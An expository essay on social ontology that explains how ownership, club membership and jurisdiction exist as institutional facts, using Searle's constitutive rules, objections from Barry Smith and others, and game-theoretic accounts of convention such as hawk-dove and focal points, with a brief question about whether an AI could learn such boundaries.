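# Title, membership and jurisdiction as institutional facts: rules, equilibria and whether an AI can learn such boundaries

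## What are institutional facts, and which boundaries depend on them?

An institutional fact is true only because people collectively treat it as true. Money is the usual example. A twenty-euro note buys lunch because people accept such notes as payment, and if they stopped, the paper would be worth almost nothing. Ownership, citizenship, marriage and a judge's authority depend on acceptance in the same way. Brute facts, such as that the note will burn or that a person is standing in a field, are true whatever anyone thinks of them.

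Some institutional facts separate my property from yours, members from outsiders, and the cases one court may decide from those that belong to another. Any such dividing line is a conventional boundary.

The study of such facts belongs to social ontology, the branch of philosophy that asks what social things are and what makes them so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) traces the subject to the Greek Sophists of the fifth century BCE, who argued over whether justice, law and language came from nature or custom. Aristotle thought money came from custom and pointed to its Greek name, *nomisma*, as evidence, since *nomos* means law or custom. In the eighteenth century, David Hume likewise explained property as a product of custom. The modern vocabulary comes mostly from the twentieth-century philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote about brute facts in 1958,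 and John Searle, who based a general theory of society on the contrast between brute and institutional facts.

### A field, a club and a court

Suppose a camera continuously films a field. It records barley, a hedge, a gate, and a man who ploughs in autumn and harvests in summer, but not who owns the land. The owner is a woman who lives two hundred kilometres away, has not visited for ten years, and lets the field to the man for a yearly rent. Anyone who had only the film would name the wrong person as the owner. The film shows who possesses the field, whereas title is the legal standing of being its owner, and one person can have title for decades while another has possession.

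A second camera, in the boathouse of a rowing club, records who comes, who carries boats to the water and who stays for a drink, but not who is a member. One of the keenest rowers is a guest who has come every Sunday for a year, while one of the members moved abroad, pays her fee and never comes. Footage of the committee voting to admit someone would show raised hands, but whether the vote admitted anybody depends on who the people were, whether enough of them were present, and what the club's rules require.

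The third camera is in a courtroom, where a judge orders the man to leave the field. It records the robe, the bench, the words of the order, and perhaps the man packing up his tools a week later. It does not record whether the case fell within the judge's jurisdiction, the range of persons, places and matters over which an authority may decide. A judge with no jurisdiction over this land, or a law student in a practice trial, could read out the same order in the same robe.

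A camera can read land registries, membership lists and statutes, but these are records of institutional facts, not the facts themselves. The philosopher Barry Smith draws this distinction for money in *The Construction of Social Reality*, a published exchange with Searle. Searle had written that money always needs some physical realisation, even if only a blip on a computer disk. Smith answers that the blip is a record of the money, and that nobody can buy anything with a blip. The two roughly agree on the basic facts. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle accepts that most money has no physical existence, that the bank keeps a record of it in magnetic traces, and that a payment consists in changes to the record.

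The same is true of the field. The entry in the land register is a mark in ink or on a magnetic disk, and a clerk can enter the wrong name. In some countries the entry settles who owns the land even if it was made by mistake, while in others it is only good evidence of ownership. A photograph of the page would look the same in either case. The register is still by far the best thing to film, but the film is useful only to someone who knows what a register does.

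### What the camera misses

*On Brute Facts* (Anscombe, 1958) comes close to the camera test with the example of a customer who asks a grocer for potatoes and receives them along with a bill. Ordinarily the customer now owes the grocer money. If the two are acting in an amateur film, the customer owes nothing, although the request, the delivery and the bill all still take place and the customer may even eat the potatoes afterwards.

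For Anscombe, the customer's debt for the potatoes consists in the request, the delivery and the bill, and in no further facts. Those events amount to a debt within the institution of buying and selling, but saying that the customer owes money does not describe that institution. Her analysis also applies to land. The woman's title to the field consists in ordinary past events, such as a purchase or an inheritance, which her society treats as making someone an owner. The camera does not record the title, partly because those events happened earlier and somewhere else, and partly because no amount of footage of the field would show the institution.

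Anscombe argues that nobody can list in advance all the circumstances that would stop a delivery from counting as a supply of potatoes. If the grocer arranges for a stranger to carry the sack off again soon afterwards, he has not supplied the customer, but one can always imagine a further circumstance that would reverse that verdict. Some dramatic changes make no difference. A customer who loses all his goods and goes to prison cannot pay, but he still owes the money. People cope because circumstances are usually normal, and they look for an exception only when something gives them reason to.

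Anscombe uses "brute" as a relative word. Leaving a sack at the door is brute relative to supplying potatoes, which is brute relative to owing money for them, which is brute relative to being solvent. Searle, whom most later writers follow, uses the word absolutely, so that a fact either needs an institution or does not. The absolute use makes examples easier to sort, but the relative use better describes how titles arise, because the facts beneath a title are often institutional already. For example, marks on paper amount to a signature, the signature completes a deed, and the deed transfers the land.

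Ownership depends on what the community accepts, so a neighbour who sincerely believes that the field is his is mistaken if the community accepts that it belongs to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of a person who owns her house because of her society's conventions. One can hold that it is simply true that she owns it, without adding "according to our conventions".

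A boundary can work physically or through people's recognition of it. A high wall stops a stranger by its height. In Searle's comparison, a knife also works through its physical structure, whereas a president or a citizen has a role only because people recognise it. Searle calls such a role a status function. *On Searle's notion of institutional facts* (2019), a short essay, recalls his story of a tribe that comes to treat a line of stones as its boundary and continues to do so after the structure has collapsed. Anyone could step over the stones, but they work as a boundary because the tribe treats them as one. A state frontier works the same way where it crosses open country. In an exposition of Searle, Tieffenbach classes frontiers as institutional things whose function is to delineate two states.

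### What an owner has

Lawyers treat ownership of a field as a bundle of rights, duties and powers rather than a single fact. The owner has rights, such as the right that strangers keep off unless she lets them on, and duties, such as paying any tax due on the land. She also has powers, meaning that she can change other people's legal position by her own act. For example, she can sell the field, after which strangers must ask the buyer for permission to enter.

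The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) analyzed rights in finer detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights compares his scheme to chemistry, likening a familiar right such as private property to a molecule made up of four kinds of element.

- A privilege is the absence of a duty. The owner does no wrong by walking across her own field.
- A claim is a right that matches somebody else's duty. Her claim that strangers keep off is the same relation as their duty to her to keep off.
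- A power is the ability to change such relations, as she does when she sells.
- An immunity is protection against another person's power. Her neighbour cannot sell the field over her head.

The film of the ploughing was misleading because the elements of ownership can be divided between people, and the man it showed did hold some of them. When the woman let the field to him, she gave up her privilege of walking on it whenever she liked, and he gained a claim to keep others off it, which in most legal systems includes her. She kept the power to sell the field and a claim to the rent.

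Membership and jurisdiction are bundles too, in different proportions.

| | A right | A duty | A power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the field | To receive the rent | To pay tax on the land | To sell it |
| Member of the club | To take out the boats | To pay the yearly fee | To vote at the general meeting |
| Judge with jurisdiction | To have the parties obey her orders | To hear both sides | To decide who may stay on the field |

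Jurisdiction is mostly power. Unlike the law student in the practice trial, the judge can change what the man on the field may do by what she says. Searle calls all these rights, duties and powers deontic powers, and thinks the whole purpose of institutional facts is to create them.

### Which side of the road

Game theory can make part of the idea of acceptance by a community precise. It is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and its simplest example is the choice of which side of the road to drive on. Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each must keep left or keep right. Neither cares which, so long as both do the same. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical paper on what conventions are, gives each driver a payoff of 1 if the choices match and 0 if they do not. In the table, the first number in each cell is driver A's payoff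 and the second is driver B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, in which the players do well by fitting their choices together and can do so in more than one way. If both keep left and one switches to the right, that driver's payoff falls from 1 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by switching alone. Both keeping left is one, and both keeping right is another. A mismatch is not, because either driver would gain by switching.

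A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do as well as on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B keeping right. A's expected payoff is *p* from keeping right and 1 − *p* from keeping left, so right is the better choice when *p* is above one half. B reasons the same way about A. Once most drivers expect others to keep right, keeping right is best for each of them, and their doing so confirms the expectation. Nothing about roads or cars favours one side, so a country that had started on the left would have had equally good reason to stay there.

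Land calls for a variant that *Convention for One* calls a complementary coordination game, in which the players succeed by doing different things, as when one dancer steps forward while the other steps back. Two farmers who want the same field are in a somewhat similar position, since it goes badly if both try to use it and well if one uses it while the other keeps off. The comparison is imperfect because each farmer would rather be the one who uses the field, and who gives way then depends on their expectations.

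Driving conventions also differ from ownership in how they can be learned. An hour of film of a road is enough to learn which side people drive on, because the convention consists in what everyone visibly does, whereas ten years of film of the field did not show who owned it. Driving on the right also gives nobody any standing, while owning a field gives a person claims against strangers. *Convention for One* argues that even a single person can have a convention, such as a woman who tips over her medicine bottle at night as a sign to herself that she has taken her pill. Title could not work for one person alone, because a claim needs somebody else to owe the duty.

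### Two answers, and a question about AI

Part of what makes the woman the owner is uncontroversial: she bought or inherited the field, and the papers are in order. The *Social Ontology* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of the conditions for belonging to a social category from the question of what sets up that category in the first place. The dispute is over the second question, which here is why buying a field in this way makes anyone its owner.

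Searle argues that rules create the status. People accept a rule under which one thing counts as another, and the owner's rights exist because they accept it. In *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria*, the philosophers Hindriks and Guala (2014) argue instead that mutual expectations sustain the status. People leave the field to its owner because each expects the others to do so, and nobody gains by being the only one to depart from the pattern. Hindriks and Guala follow Hume and the American philosopher David Lewis, who analysed conventions as solutions to coordination problems. They still give rules a role, as the form in which people represent the pattern to themselves.

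The two answers can seem to describe the same thing until practice departs from the rule. Hindriks and Guala describe North American highways where the official limit is 65 miles per hour but many cars travel between 65 and 75. If the police fine only drivers who go well over the limit, drivers have a reason to stay below about 75 but no strong reason to stay below 65. Someone watching the road would put the limit at 75, while someone reading the statute would put it at 65. Both would have learned something true, but the difference matters to a driver who ends up in court.

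Some proposals for making AI safe require a system to respect boundaries by leaving other people's things alone, staying out of places that have not admitted it, and acting only within the authority someone has given it. Sensors can detect a wall or a locked door, but title, membership and jurisdiction leave only scattered, indirect traces, such as a rent payment, a name on a list, or a man packing up his tools after a judge has ruled. An AI might be able to infer the boundaries from enough of these traces. If it can't, someone must specify them and say which country's law decides what they mean.

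## Do rules of the form "X counts as Y" create these boundaries?

Searle set out his answer in two books, *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and *Making the Social World* (2010). He asks how the woman can own the field if the world consists entirely of particles in fields of force, since a complete physical description of the field would not mention an owner. *Just What is Social Ontology?* notes that Searle does not allow himself to answer by adding a second, social world to the physical one. He therefore has to explain owners, members and judges in terms of animals with minds.

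Searle separates two senses of "subjective". Pain is subjective because it exists only when somebody feels it. The claim that Rembrandt painted better than Rubens is subjective because it is a matter of opinion. Title, like pain, depends on minds, because it could not exist without people's attitudes. But whether the woman owns the field is a matter of fact, like the year of Rembrandt's birth.

### Functions, acceptance and two kinds of rule

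People assign functions to things. One person can use a stump as a chair, and a group can use a log as a bench. Searle calls the group's shared attitude collective intentionality, meaning that its members intend, believe or accept something as a "we", as when a violinist intends her playing as part of the orchestra's performance. He thinks wolves hunting in a pack have it too. A group can use a log as a bench without any institution, because the log's shape lets it hold people up.

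Institutions begin when a group assigns a status function, as Searle's tribe does when it keeps treating the stones of its fallen wall as a boundary. When such assignments become regular, they take the form of a rule. Searle distinguishes two kinds of rule. A regulative rule governs behaviour that could exist without it, as table manners govern eating. A constitutive rule makes a new kind of behaviour possible. Without the rules of chess, for example, people could move pieces of wood around a board, but they couldn't give check.

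Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". "Shut the gate behind you" is a regulative rule, since people can walk through gates without it. "Whoever receives a signed deed from the owner counts as the new owner" is constitutive, because without some rule of this kind people could occupy land but not own it.

The formula becomes powerful when the Y of one rule serves as the X of the next. In Searle's example, making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, and making the promise counts as entering a contract. The table shows similar chains for the field, the club and the court. The rows are typical cases, since details vary between legal systems and between clubs.

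| Boundary | X | counts as Y | in context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Marks in ink | A signature | The owner makes them, meaning to sign |
| | A signed paper | A deed | It identifies the land and the buyer in the form the law requires |
| | Delivery or registration of the deed | Transfer of title | The person who signed owned the land |
| Membership | Raised hands | Votes | The hands belong to committee members at a proper meeting |
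| | A majority of votes | Admission of a member | Enough of the committee is present |
| Jurisdiction | A minister's signed letter | Appointment of a judge | A statute gives the minister that power |
| | The judge's words | A binding order | The land and the dispute fall within her court's range |

Most of what a camera misses is the context, listed in the table's last column. The law student in the practice trial performs the right X, and even wears the robe, but no order results because the context is wrong. The contexts themselves contain many institutional facts, such as who sits on the committee. Searle regards this as a strength of the theory. Certain words count as getting married in California only if a qualified official is present, and being a qualified official is itself an institutional fact. Similarly, a judge's status depends on her letter of appointment, which depends on the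 minister's authority, which depends on the statute, and eventually on a highest legal rule, whose standing is a separate problem.

Statuses also connect across institutions. The tenant's rent goes into a bank account, the state taxes it, and the tax office relies on the land register to know whom to bill. A community could hardly change its rules about title without changing anything else.

### Declarations, powers and reasons

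Searle's 2010 theory bases the formula on a speech act, the declaration. Someone who declares war, for example, creates a state of war by declaring it. Searle holds that such declarations, which he calls Status Function Declarations, create and maintain all institutional reality. Courts often use a mixed form that he calls an assertive declaration. The court first finds that the defendant did the act and then pronounces him guilty. A ruling on who owns a field also has both parts, since the judge has to find out who bought what from whom before declaring the owner.

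Searle argues that institutional facts require language, using a dog as his example. A dog can see a man carry a ball across a line, but it cannot see him score a touchdown, even if it is trained to bark whenever a man with a ball crosses the line. The same light reaches the dog's eyes and ours, but the dog has no way to represent the crossing as something more than a crossing. Searle counts any symbol that could do this as language in a broad sense. The philosopher Colin McGinn, whom Tieffenbach quotes in *The Sounds of Institutional Facts*, wonders why anyone has to say anything. If people have the concept of marriage and all apply it to a couple, the couple seems to be married already. This objection has some force against a theory of spoken declarations, but less against the claim that people must at least represent the status to themselves.

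The declarations create power. Searle's second formula is "We accept (S has power (S does A))", where S is a person and A an act. Applied to the field, it means that we accept that the woman has the power to sell. Searle treats an obligation as a negative power, so the same formula covers her duty to pay the land tax. "X counts as Y" settles who the owner is, and the power formula gives what an owner may and must do. Because a field cannot exercise a right, *What Is an Institution?* (2007) gives the power to whoever stands in the appropriate relation to the thing with the status.

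Powers matter to Searle because they give people reasons. Suppose a neighbour's sheep are hungry, the barley is ripe and nobody is watching. If the neighbour recognises that the field is the woman's and the crop her tenant's, he has a reason to keep the sheep out, whatever he wants. Searle calls this a desire-independent reason for action. An animal that defends its territory gives its rivals a reason to be afraid but, as far as Searle can tell, no desire-independent reason to stay out.

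The term "desire-independent" can sound odd, since people badly want land, money and office. Searle replies that owning a field is worth wanting only because other people treat the ownership as a reason to keep off it, whether or not they want to.

Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, defend Searle's claim that attitudes can produce obligations. In his example, a person who promises to do something is obliged to do it because people collectively accept that promising creates an obligation. Butchard and D'Amico deny that this account is circular, even though the attitude already includes the idea of obligation. On their reading, the attitudes are real features of human psychology, and whatever they constitute is equally real. That seems right for obligations inside an institution, but Searle's theory leaves open whether anyone morally ought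 to respect a particular distribution of land.

A status can also carry only some of its usual powers. Searle takes from the economist Hernando de Soto the case of landholders in countries such as Egypt who have no deeds. Their neighbours acknowledge them as owners, so on Searle's account the status exists and carries powers. But those powers stop where the larger society requires official proof, so the state cannot tax them as owners and no bank will lend against the land. Whether "we accept" a status therefore depends on who "we" are, and a village and a land registry can differ about who owns the same field.

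### When there is no X

Barry Smith's point about bank balances is a problem for the formula, because if a record is not the thing it records, many statuses have no physical object to serve as X. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, his exchange with Searle, he extends the point to title. He thinks the deeds in the owner's safe only record her property right, as an IOU records a debt, and do not count as the right itself.

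Smith imagines a Dutch painting that is found in the cellars of the Lucca family in Genoa, ninety years after a meeting in Amsterdam. A ten-year investigation finds no competing claim and establishes the family as the rightful owners. If they own the painting now, he argues, they also owned it throughout the years when no document recorded their ownership.

He also cites the border of Colorado, which corresponds to no line in the rock. Searle answers that the line is as much a brute fact as the edge of any physical object, even if it has no width. That is not very convincing, because a physical object ends at its edge, while only the state's authority ends at Colorado's border.

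On money, however, Searle's reply to Smith concedes that his earlier account was mistaken. By 2006 he had adopted Smith's phrase "free-standing Y terms" for statuses that don't rest on any object, with the corporation as his main example. The law of a state such as California lets people create a corporation by declaration. The corporation needs a mailing address, officers and stockholders, but it is not identical to any physical thing, person or group of people. If it were identical to its stockholders, they would be liable for its debts, which the arrangement is meant to prevent. The rowing club is similar, since it would survive a boathouse fire and the replacement of all its members.

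Searle uses blindfold chess, which has no physical board or pieces, to explain what remains when there is no physical object. Having a queen in blindfold chess means having certain powers of movement against an opponent. Similarly, having a thousand dollars means having the power to buy things. When there is no object, the person holds the power directly.

In *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics*, Larue (2022) argues that Searle conceded too much. Bank records are stored on physical machines, and if every bank lost its records, the money would vanish, much as a hundred-dollar bill does when it is burnt. It also doesn't matter that copying a record leaves the balance unchanged, since people often sign two or three copies of an employment contract and still have one job.

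Larue is right that some statuses could not last without records. Smith (2012), in *How to Do Things with Documents*, himself develops de Soto's idea that many modern social entities exist because documents support them. But a document can support an entity without being identical to it. After a fire at a land registry, officials try to reconstruct who owned what, which would make no sense if the fire had destroyed the titles along with the paper.

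The concession weakens the theory less than it might seem to. Searle points out that a promise made on Tuesday still binds on Friday, though the sounds that made it are gone. The X is needed only to create the status, which can then continue without it. In the woman's case, the X was her purchase of the field, perhaps decades ago.

### Menger's traders

Another objection concerns the "we". Searle reasons that people must assign a status function together because it cannot work through a thing's physical features. In *Searle and Menger on Money* (2010), Tieffenbach replies that a single person can assign one. Searle could decide that the full moon is to remind him to trim his sideburns, though nothing in its physical make-up suits it to the task. Every man in California could adopt the same private rule without any of them doing it jointly. Tieffenbach grants that a reminder is not an institution,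 so she takes an example of a real institution that arises this way from the work of the Austrian economist Carl Menger (1840–1921).

Menger begins with barter. A man who wants to trade a goat for a coat has to find somebody who has a coat and wants a goat, which may take a long time. He does better to swap the goat for something that many people want, such as cowry shells, and offer the shells to whoever has a coat. Others reason the same way for their own benefit. Each trader who takes shells makes them easier to pass on, which gives the next trader a stronger reason to take them, until nearly everyone does. The group now uses shells as money, although nobody proposed or agreed to this and perhaps nobody noticed it happening.

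Tieffenbach then uses the story to object to Menger. A trader called Sam runs short of shells and starts offering coconuts, which also sell well. He may be acting against his long-term interest, but he wrongs nobody, and no one is entitled to rebuke him. Searle would take this to show that Menger has left out rights and duties. Menger could reply that duties come later, when the state makes the use of one good legally binding and people obey for fear of the penalty. Searle rejects that too, arguing that an obligation is not the same as a fear of consequences. Tieffenbach concludes that the right view lies somewhere between Searle's and Menger's. It would have to include real obligations without requiring participants to understand the institution as dancers understand their ballet.

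How much of this applies to the field depends on whether Menger's traders have money or only a very popular good. That is hard to settle for shells, because a trader gets nearly everything he wants from them as long as others will accept them. Ownership has no such intermediate case. An owner's claim consists in other people's duty to keep off the field, so privately believing that it is hers gives her no claim. Tieffenbach sees no circumstance in which it would make sense to privately count a yellow line as the frontier of one's property. The same is true of membership and jurisdiction, since a man cannot make himself a member of a club by adopting a private rule.

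Larue's general answer to such stories is that an institution's origin is a matter for historians and does not show what the institution is. This hardly affects Tieffenbach's argument, since she admits that Menger's story is historically implausible and uses it to test what money minimally requires. Her argument also weakens Searle's orchestra example. Searle allowed in 1995 that money might have evolved without anyone thinking they were imposing a new function. Tieffenbach objects that a joint act nobody is aware of looks just like a side effect, such as litter piling up in a park. Most people who respect titles could not state the rule by which a deed transfers land. If they accept that rule, they do so by going along with it and relying on lawyers, so "collective acceptance" has to be loose enough to include them.

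### Can everyone be wrong about who owns the field?

Smith describes a case in which a community accepts the wrong person as an owner, which should be impossible if acceptance makes someone an owner. A man murders the owner of a house, buries her in the cellar and alters the registration documents, so everybody believes the house is his. In Smith's words, "I count as the owner; but I am not the owner."

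Searle's defence separates types (kinds of thing) from tokens (single instances). A community's acceptance settles what it takes to be an owner or a dollar bill, but everyone may be mistaken about whether a particular person or piece of paper meets those conditions. Tieffenbach gives an example in *The Sounds of Institutional Facts*. A player scores a touchdown just as a drug-induced amnesia strikes everyone present, so nobody registers the points. Her intuition is that the team has still scored six points, and that it is unfair that nobody counted them.

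Searle replies to Smith by appealing to "preferred criteria". On his account, when we call a boundary the real one although people do not treat it as real, we mean that they have criteria for boundaries and that those criteria should prevail over their current practice. The murderer's neighbours accept that houses pass by sale, gift or inheritance, and not by killing. If they knew what was in the cellar, they would apply the rule they already have and conclude that the house had never been his. Larue, by contrast, thinks that Searle can treat even counterfeit money as an institution with its own status and powers. That fits the practice less well, because heirs who expose a fraud claim what was already theirs, and do not ask the neighbours to start accepting them as owners from now on.

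The Berlin Wall is a larger case of the same kind. In nearly every practical context people counted the Wall as the border, but Smith points out that the responsible authorities, including East Germany's, recognised a border some metres away. The strip between the two belonged to East Germany but could be reached only from West Berlin. Anyone who learned the border by watching where people stopped would have put it in the wrong place.

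If title consists in meeting criteria that people accept, a community's property rules cannot themselves be false, though they may be cruel or stupid. Searle tells Smith that it is a fundamental mistake to suppose that some fact wholly independent of human observers settles whose property a painting really is. In his later reply to Hindriks and Guala, *Status functions and institutional facts*, he says that any theory should start by distinguishing the institution of private property from the fact that this car is mine.

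However, the line between item and rule shifts, because some rules rest on others. Suppose everyone in a country believes that ten years' possession makes a squatter the owner, but the statute requires twenty. They are all wrong about a rule of title. They can be wrong because they also accept a higher rule, that whatever the legislature enacts is law, and under that rule the statute is an item. Searle's immunity from error therefore applies only to rules that rest on no further accepted rule.

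In Smith's strongest cases, people accept rival criteria. After 1945 the East German administration blacked out old entries in the land registers or removed the pages, and wrote in new owners. After reunification three parties might hold title to one house: the current occupant, who had bought it from the East German state; a refugee who had bought it from the Nazi government in the 1930s; and the Jewish family that had fled before that sale. On the island of Rügen a local office reported up to twelve claimants for a single property. Smith argues that no context has priority over the others in determining who counts as the owner, and that if one does, its priority is a social fact that also needs explaining.

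Searle replies that he never offered an algorithm for settling such disputes. The parties are competing for the right to assign the status, and judges, political movements or armies will decide between them. His theory describes what they are fighting over. That description is fair, but Searle does not dwell on one consequence. Until one set of criteria prevails, there may be no fact about who owns the house, and a complete record of what everybody accepts would show only that they disagree.

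## How can shared expectations draw a line that nobody decreed?

Searle's account starts from a rule that people accept, whereas David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), described how people could come to respect one another's possessions before anyone had stated a rule about them. Suppose two neighbours can each carry off the other's crops. Each sees that he is better off leaving the other's goods alone, as long as the other does the same. Once both have made this plain, each holds back because he expects the other to. Hume called this arrangement a convention and denied that it was a promise. He compared it to two men rowing a boat, who fall into a common stroke without promising each other anything.

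Hume thought keeping promises was itself a convention, so property could not have begun with a contract. He also thought that stable possession, transfer by consent and the keeping of promises all came before government. The economist Robert Sugden (2005), in *Property*, quotes his claim that the convention "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression", as people experience the inconvenience of breaking it. Sugden then asks whether self-enforcing property rules could develop among people who have no legal system and care only about their own interests. Answering this requires a more exact idea of a convention than Hume gave, and a model of people who want the same land.

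### Lewis's definition

David Lewis worked out the exact idea in *Convention* (1969). He considers a population whose members keep meeting in the same kind of situation, and a regularity in what they do there. In the case of land, the population might be a village, the situation two villagers wanting the same plot, and the regularity that whoever got there first uses it while the other keeps off. Lewis counts a regularity as a convention if the following hold in almost every such meeting, and if it is common knowledge that they hold:

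1. Almost everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform.
3. Almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about all the possible combinations of actions.
4. Almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, provided that almost everyone does.
5. Some other regularity is possible, incompatible with this one, and almost everyone would have the same preference for it if almost everyone conformed to it.

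The word "almost" allows for the occasional trespasser. In clause 4, "any one more person" includes oneself, which excludes many useful practices. If most villagers keep their ditches clear, everyone's land drains better, but each villager might still prefer to let his own stretch fill with weeds, so someone has to press him to do his share. A driver in a country where people keep right needs no such pressure, because he wants to keep right himself.

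Clause 5 requires an alternative that people would follow if everyone else did. Villagers stay off the lake when the ice is thin, and they expect one another to do so, but this is not a convention because they would not walk on thin ice even if everyone else did. Keeping right on the road is a convention because keeping left would have worked equally well.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Without common knowledge, each villager might leave a plot to the first arrival while believing that the others do so from fear of ghosts. The villagers would behave alike, but none would think that the others were relying on him, and Lewis does not call that a convention. People don't have to think through the endless series to have common knowledge. If two people watch the same event and each sees the other watching, they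 have grounds for every step.

Clause 3 is awkward for property, because when two people want the same field, each would prefer to be the one who gets it. Lewis left the clause out when he restated his definition in 1975. Guala and Hindriks, in *A Unified Social Ontology*, think his theory extends easily to cases where people disagree about which outcome is best.

### Two people and one field

Hindriks and Guala use a game of this kind as a simple model of private property. Two people, A and B, come upon the same piece of land, and each either uses it or abstains. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

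| | B uses | B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A abstains** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both claimants use the land, they fight, and if both abstain, the land goes to waste. Biologists call this game hawk-dove and economists call it chicken.

The game has two Nash equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice. In one, A uses and B abstains. A would get 1 instead of 2 by abstaining, and B would get 0 instead of 1 by using. In the other, the roles are reversed. But A and B are alike in every way the table records, so neither has a reason to be the one who gives way.

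If nothing distinguishes A from B, they can only choose at random. Let *q* be the probability that B uses the land. If A uses it, A gets 0 with probability *q* and 2 with probability 1 − *q*, or 2(1 − *q*) on average. If A abstains, A gets 1 whatever B does. The two choices are equally good for A when 2(1 − *q*) = 1, which means *q* is one half. The same holds for B. Each using the land with probability one half is therefore also an equilibrium, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. Each player gets 1 on average, the same as if both had stayed away. They fight a quarter of the time, neither uses the land another quarter of the time, and exactly one of them uses it the remaining half.

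Guala and Hindriks describe this gamble as two people tossing separate coins in private. They then have a third person toss a single coin in public and announce which of the two may use the land. Both players see the toss, and each sees that the other sees it. If A expects B to follow the announcement, A does best to follow it too. After each toss, one player uses the land and the other abstains, so each averages 1.5, halfway between 2 and 1.

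The public coin produces a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann first studied in the 1970s. Each player follows a strategy of the form "if the signal is this, do that", and nobody can gain by abandoning their strategy while the others keep to theirs. The signal can be anything the players can observe, even if it has no effect on their payoffs.

The order of arrival can serve as the signal instead of a coin toss. Suppose the rule is that whoever came first uses the land. The first-comer expects the latecomer to keep off, so she gets 2 by using the land and would get 1 by abstaining. The latecomer expects her to use it, so he gets 1 by abstaining and would get 0 by using it too, and so neither gains by departing from the rule.

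Under the rule, a person who is first in a fraction *f* of his meetings averages 2*f* + (1 − *f*), or 1 + *f*. Someone who is first half the time averages 1.5, and someone who is first once in ten meetings averages 1.1, which is still more than he would get by gambling. Even a person who is never first does no worse than he would by gambling, and he would be worse off fighting in any single meeting. The villagers now have a line between land that is theirs to use and land that is not, though nobody announced it.

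### The latecomer's rule

The opposite rule works equally well in this game. Under it, whoever arrives second uses the land and the first-comer gives way. The table shows a villager's average earnings from each of four strategies, depending on which rule everyone else follows. It assumes that he arrives first in half of the encounters.

| His strategy | Others follow "the first-comer uses it" | Others follow "the latecomer uses it" |
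|---|---|---|
| Always use | 1 | 1 |
| Always abstain | 1 | 1 |
| Use only when first | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Use only when second | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In either column the villager does best to follow the rule that the others follow, and he earns the same 1.5. The latecomer's rule is therefore the alternative that Lewis's fifth clause requires, and the payoffs do not determine where the boundary will fall. Someone who knew the whole table would know that the villagers could divide the land peacefully, but not which of two people in a field would have to leave.

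The latecomer's rule seems absurd because a farmer living under it could never harvest anything. He would have to give up his field to the next person who came along, who would have to give it up in turn. Biologists call this the problem of infinite regress. The game leaves it out because it treats each meeting as separate and attaches a fixed payoff to the land, however briefly anyone holds it.

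Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, collect several other reasons why real contests favour the holder. Someone already on the land may have an advantage in a fight. She has learned who the neighbours are and where the best spots are, and if she lost she would have to learn all this again elsewhere. People also tend to value a thing more once they have it, a tendency called the endowment effect.

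Animal contests are strong evidence that custom alone doesn't explain why holders tend to keep their territory. Males of the butterfly *Pararge aegeria* hold patches of sunlight on the woodland floor, where they meet females. When a second male enters an occupied patch, the two skirmish briefly and the intruder nearly always leaves. Fabbri and colleagues cite a survey of 100 papers on animal contests in which 84 species followed the rule that the holder keeps the territory and only one followed the reverse. Butterflies have no customs about property, so natural selection must have favoured the holder's rule for reasons that the simple game omits.

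These reasons count against the latecomer's rule but not against many others. People could keep their land long enough to harvest it if each field went to the nearest household, the oldest claimant, or the family with graves on it. Each of these rules is also a correlated equilibrium if people expect one another to follow it. Guala and Hindriks think one could construct thousands, including rules that depend on the weather or the day of the week, and they acknowledge that game theory cannot explain which signals people will use. Unlike a butterfly, which has only one signal available, people have to settle on one of many, often without discussing it.

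### Heads, tails and Grand Central Station

The economist Thomas Schelling found in the 1950s that people are surprisingly good at matching each other's choices without communicating. He asked 42 people to name heads or tails and told them that they would win if they gave the same answer as an unseen partner. Thirty-six said heads and six said tails, so two people drawn from the group would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random. He also asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if the two had not agreed on a place, and the most common answer was Grand Central Station.

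Schelling called such an answer a focal point. It need not be the best option, and people need no good reason to prefer it. In his words, "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key". Lewis adopted the idea and called it salience, meaning that one option stands out from the rest. He thought the most common source of salience was precedent, as when drivers keep right because everyone knows that everyone has kept right before.

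Schelling asked his questions informally. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested the idea under controlled conditions with 178 people. They wanted to know whether people match because the same answers happen to occur to them, or because they think about what will occur to others. They told one group simply to pick an answer to each question, and the other to try to give the same answer as a partner.

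*An Experiment on Intercultural Tacit Coordination* (Abitbol, 2009) describes three kinds of salience that its experiment was meant to separate. An option has primary salience if it comes to a person's mind first when they have no reason to prefer any option. It has secondary salience if they choose it because they expect it to come to other people's minds first. It has Schelling salience if they choose it by a rule that would lead both players to the same answer if both used it, such as "choose the one that is unlike the rest".

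People who were only picking an answer matched one another more often than chance would predict, and people who were trying to match did so even more often. Given heads or tails, 87 per cent of those trying to match chose heads. So primary salience exists, but people also reason about one another. The comparison could not separate secondary from Schelling salience, since either would improve the second group's results.

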